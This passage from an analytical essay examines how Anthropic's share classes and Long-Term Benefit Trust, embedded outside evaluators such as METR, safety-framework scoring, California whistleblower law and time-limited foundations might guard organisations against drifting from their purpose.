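| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
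| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, also with a single share | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The trust's share lets it elect four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by a general vote, which the founders control as long as they agree. If most of them can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

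Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with backgrounds such as AI safety and national security, meant to make directors balance profit and purpose at "key junctures". The trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits, though Anthropic pays them. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the others are the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the security analyst Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body.

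Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A group that picks its own members can keep to its purpose for a long time or quietly lose interest in it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

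The founders' voting majority came late. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve it before the offering. The filing, quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Michels's party officials would have said the same of themselves. Without the founders' votes, though, three directors would answer to investors who mostly bought in to make money. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would keep their votes if they did, so they gain more power than money from this arrangement.

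Founder control is now common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's version is unusual because it gives the founders less than full control of the board and because it ends. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Anthropic is trying to settle in advance what happens when its trusted founders have gone, a problem Weber would have recognised.

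It is harder to say who can change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could check the trustees, and the required majority was due to rise over the years. For a long time, outsiders could not read the detailed terms. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the charter then in force did not let shareholders override the trust, so any way of dismantling it had to be in a private agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque four days before the filing.

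According to the filing, the trust's directors can block most changes to the charter if they act together, because under Delaware law a board must propose a change before shareholders can vote on it. The founders can also block most changes, because they hold more than half of the general vote. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

### A profitable model that the trust's directors want to delay

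Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $2 billion a month. The four directors the trust elected want to delay its release for three months because they think the tests for sabotage are incomplete. The founders want to release it now.

The trustees can't order a delay. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The executives normally decide on releases, and Frazier found nothing in the filing that explicitly requires them to leave the decision to the board. So the four directors would have to find out about the problem in time and then put it to a vote. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which should help.

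If all four vote for the delay, they win four to three. The board can then instruct Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and replace him if he refuses. The founders' 50.1% is of little use at this point, because shareholders don't vote on individual products and the founders' share can't remove directors whom the trust elected.

The trust has less control over one of the four seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that when the trust chooses this "designated" director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee.

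Now suppose the designated director agrees with the founders, making the vote four to three for release. The trust tries to replace the director, the committee refuses, and the employees decide. Many of them joined because they cared about safety, but many also own shares that would probably rise if the model were released. In a close dispute, the staff therefore have the deciding vote. OpenAI's staff had much the same power in 2023, but Anthropic's rules grant it formally.

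The trust can lose its board majority through an empty seat as well as through a disloyal director. One of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026, according to loops, and was still vacant when Anthropic filed in October. With only three directors from the trust, the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least five months, the trust therefore could not count on the majority that is supposed to be its main power.

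The cost of a three-month delay, $6 billion in this example, would probably not decide the matter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. That is $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A three-month delay would not threaten the company, though a delay of a year or two might.

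The founders could argue that delay defeats the purpose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development, and that the pace of development has to be managed across the industry. A trustee who accepts this will find it hard to justify any delay that competitors don't match. Anthropic gave the same argument for dropping its promise to pause.

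If the founders still lost, they could threaten to leave. If five of the seven left, their special share would lapse after 90 days, and the trust would have more formal power than ever, but over a company without most of its leaders. Knowing this, the four directors might well accept a shorter delay. The founders and the trust have not had a public disagreement of this kind, and the founders' decision in November to postpone a training run suggests that they don't always want to go faster.

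### Why some safeguards held and others did not

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | Whom its guardians depend on | What happened when it became costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundations | The foundation's board, under state supervision | The board, with the state's permission | Mainly the income from the company | They kept control, but seldom had to give up profit for it |
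| Ben & Jerry's independent board | The board itself, by suing | In practice the owner changed who could serve | The owner, for money, staff and operations | The owner prevailed |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The board | The board | Employees who could leave, and Microsoft | It reversed itself within days |
| OpenAI's foundation since 2025 | The foundation, its safety committee and two attorneys general | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general of major changes | The company's value and information, and directors who serve on both boards | No publicly known test |
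| Anthropic's trust | The directors it elects | Most changes need both the board and the founders | Anthropic, for pay and information | No publicly known test |

The legal power to enforce a purpose was not enough to protect it. Ben & Jerry's board sued twice, but it could not run a factory or pay its own directors. OpenAI's board could dismiss anyone but had no way to make people stay. The Danish companies, by contrast, depend on the foundations that control them, and no other owner can take that control away. Whether the company depends on the body guarding its purpose therefore seems to matter more than the wording of the charter, although the Danish cases are a weak test because purpose and profit so rarely conflict there.

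Control over amendments matters most when an outsider holds it. Carlsberg's foundation had to convince the state that its change was justified. At OpenAI, the attorneys general stopped the nonprofit from giving up control. Of these cases, that comes closest to a purpose surviving a more profitable alternative. But outside consent slows revision, and an AI company may have good reasons to change a rule within weeks. It is probably best to require outside consent for changes to the purpose or the guardians' powers, and to leave safety procedures easier to change.

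By these standards, Anthropic's trust is better placed than OpenAI's board was in 2023. Its trustees own no shares, and investors can't outvote it. According to Zinner, Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither has general voting rights. Investors can still apply pressure without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Google also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, and Anthropic can draw on some of its financing only when its contracts allow. There is no evidence, Zinner notes, that a supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

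In all the AI structures, almost nobody outside the company can act if the people meant to protect its mission do nothing. California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to its commitments because a charity still controls it. No charity controls Anthropic, so if its trustees left a seat empty for years or always agreed with the founders, the public would have no obvious way to make the trust do its job. A shareholder could complain only that the directors had badly balanced profit and public benefit. Anthropic could narrow this gap by giving an independent body the right to go to court when the trust fails to act.

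## Outside inspection and planned endings

Charters and trusts do little good if nobody outside an organisation can find out what it is doing. Inspectors can find out, but in most industries the company they inspect hires and pays them, which gives them a reason to go easy on it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make inspectors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of a better way to organise these audits.

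Under the old system, each plant chose its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid auditors only about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors must have reported measurements they didn't take.

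The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
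4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, with most readings just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

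Pollution fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced those limits. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above. Honest reports changed what plants did only where a penalty was likely. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. With the most extreme readings capped, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

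The trial tested the four rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors started reporting noticeably more pollution as soon as pay for accuracy was introduced, which is the best clue to a single rule's effect, although nobody randomised the timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue, convincingly, that the rules depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, auditors can collect a higher fee and still invent numbers. Even with checks, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants still choose them.

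The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300. But two years is a short time, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. AI companies mostly choose their own inspectors too, but the terms differ.

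Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR would have nearly the same access as employees. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its own staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

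According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This avoids the kind of fee that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But METR needs access to do this work, and Anthropic decides whether that access continues. An evaluator afraid of losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor afraid of losing a client.

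Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can send METR away, whereas a bank can't send away its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it inspects. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of METR's staff. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the complaint by letting METR publish without a veto but don't address the social ties.

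The first major report from inside Anthropic came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team of about two and a half full-time people who held some fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair worry for a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but a company protecting commercial secrets would give the same reason.

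METR adds that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a much broader right than the categories announced in October would allow. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied. The redactions were heavier than in METR's pilot earlier in the year, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

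Even so, the public learnt of a caveat that Anthropic had left out of its published risk report. That report, from August, described the speed-up in the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two in the private version but conceded that the true figure might well be higher. The caveat mattered because two is the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and without an outside reader the public would probably not have heard of it. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an earlier risk report, the second of which took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

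For years, OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. OpenAI describes this as open-ended work in which the teams use their own methods. Such testing shows what a model can do, but little about how the company behaves. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With four assessors rather than one, OpenAI would gain less by dropping a critical one, and the move would be more conspicuous. The assessors could also check one another's work if their scopes overlapped enough.

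The third arrangement covers more companies but commits them to less. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. Each company is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its safety controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

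| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the company can keep out of the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, often too little for a real audit | In practice, nearly anything, by choosing a lenient auditor | Little, because the regulator didn't trust the reports |
| Gujarat, trial | A random draw | A central fund, with a bonus for accuracy | Nothing | A warning, a fine or closure, mostly for the worst plants |
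| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR takes no fee | Information in set categories | Publicity |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | METR takes no fee, and the terms for the others are less clear | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay | Publicity |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | No published deadline requires a public report | Review by a committee of the company's own board |

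The accord's auditors look most like those under Gujarat's old system. They won't necessarily lie, because a large audit firm has a reputation to lose and most of the Gujarati auditors did not. But Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation did not keep American credit-rating agencies reliable before the 2008 financial crisis, and a few firms dominated that market.

None of the three AI arrangements includes random checks on the inspectors, though these would be the easiest feature to copy. A second team could repeat a sample of METR's work with the same access. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few groups can do the work and each needs months to learn how a company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign each one an evaluator for two or three years.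 The trial also suggests that somebody needs the power to act on what the evaluators find. At present, only the companies themselves and readers of the reports can do so.

Inspection has a more basic limit as a protection against drift. An auditor compares a company's conduct with its current rules, so someone also has to monitor changes to those rules. Anthropic, for example, could have passed every check in an audit in January 2026, dropped its commitment to pause in February, and passed every check again in March.

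### Scoring the written rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the safety frameworks of twelve companies. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The researchers work at SaferAI, which took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

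They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One criterion asks whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. Companies score higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". Anthropic's four marks were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%, the highest overall score. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting what others had already written.

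G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on outside audit because it promised one every year. Anthropic scored 75% because its reviews would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI scored 50%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic's later terms for METR partly make such a promise, but they come from an announcement, not the framework.

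Repeated scoring makes it easier to notice when a promise gets weaker. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places, without clearly explaining why. An unexplained retreat is a much better sign of drift than a low score. Stelling and colleagues contrast xAI's changes with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came out too late to be scored but included reasons for its changes.

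The scores measure documents, and companies don't always do what they promise in them. xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A company with weaker models may also find it easy to promise a lot, because it is unlikely to have to keep those promises soon. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is the kind of conflict of interest an auditor should avoid.

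### Legal protection for employees

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of them if they report it. The law also requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, but the law lets a court examine what used to be a voluntary promise.

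California law already protected workers who reported lawbreaking. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that may be legal, which matters because few laws deal specifically with AI. A company may not punish safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. Employees who are punished can sue, and once they show that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove it would have done the same anyway.

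These protections would help with a hidden test result much more than with drift. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out most engineers. They don't cover talking to a journalist, so they wouldn't have protected Daniel Kokotajlo when he publicly criticized OpenAI. And an employee who thinks the company has slowly stopped caring about its mission usually has no specific danger to report.

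Company policy can go further than the law. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on protecting staff who speak up, while OpenAI scored 25%. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, devotes one part to both independent verification and whistleblowers.

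### Foundations that plan to close

Inspection and whistleblowing can catch drift. A few rich donors have tried planned endings, which are meant to leave less time for drift to happen.

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up his fund in 1917. In 1928 he told its trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death, because he thought permanent foundations became bureaucratic and came to do their work out of routine. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, created the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. It gave away about $8 billion, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion more and close at the end of 2045.

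A fixed closing date should work best against the kind of goal displacement seen in the Townsend clubs. If an organisation is certain to close, its leaders can't put its survival ahead of its purpose. They also have less reason to hoard money or avoid controversy. A closing date would have settled what the polio foundation should do after the vaccine, though perhaps its volunteers would have wanted a different outcome.

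There is very little evidence that planned endings prevent drift in practice. Neither of the two foundations that have closed kept to one course. Rosenwald's fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South, but it ended that programme in 1932 and moved towards fellowships and race relations. Its official purpose, the well-being of mankind, was too broad for anyone to show that the fund had drifted. Atlantic put more money into political advocacy in the 2000s, its founder, Feeney, grew unhappy with its direction, and its president left in 2011. Feeney was still alive to intervene, so he may have done more than the deadline to keep Atlantic to his wishes.

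Comparing foundations that close with foundations that last would also mislead, because the ones that last have more time to drift. Suppose every foundation has a 3% chance of drifting in any given year, whether or not it has a closing date. The chance that it has drifted after *t* years is 1 − 0.97^*t*, or about 46% after 20 years and 95% after 100. The short-lived foundations would look much more faithful even if the deadline changed nobody's behavior. A fair comparison would use foundations of the same age, with and without a closing date, and there seems to be no good study that does this.

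Donors can also change their deadlines. The Gates Foundation once planned to close 50 years after the death of its last trustee, later changed that to 20 years after its founders' deaths, and now plans to close in 2045. Both changes brought the closing date forward, but donors who can do that can usually also postpone it.

A deadline for closing a fund has definite drawbacks. Experienced staff start looking for other jobs years before the end, and some may favour grantees who could hire them. The organisations the fund supports may lose their largest donor all at once. The money may also run short at a bad time. Rosenwald's fund held mostly Sears shares, which collapsed after 1929, and it had to cut back just as the Depression made its work more urgent.

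Timing is the main difficulty for AI safety, because nobody knows when the danger will be greatest. A funder that closes in 2032 may have no money left when it is most needed, while one that saves for 2060 may hold back money that could help now. A company such as Anthropic could hardly set a closing date while it competes for customers and staff. Campaign groups and funders could use a milder version, in which the organisation closes unless its donors or members vote every five years to renew it. Most would probably vote to carry on, but the leaders would at least have to explain what the organisation is now for.
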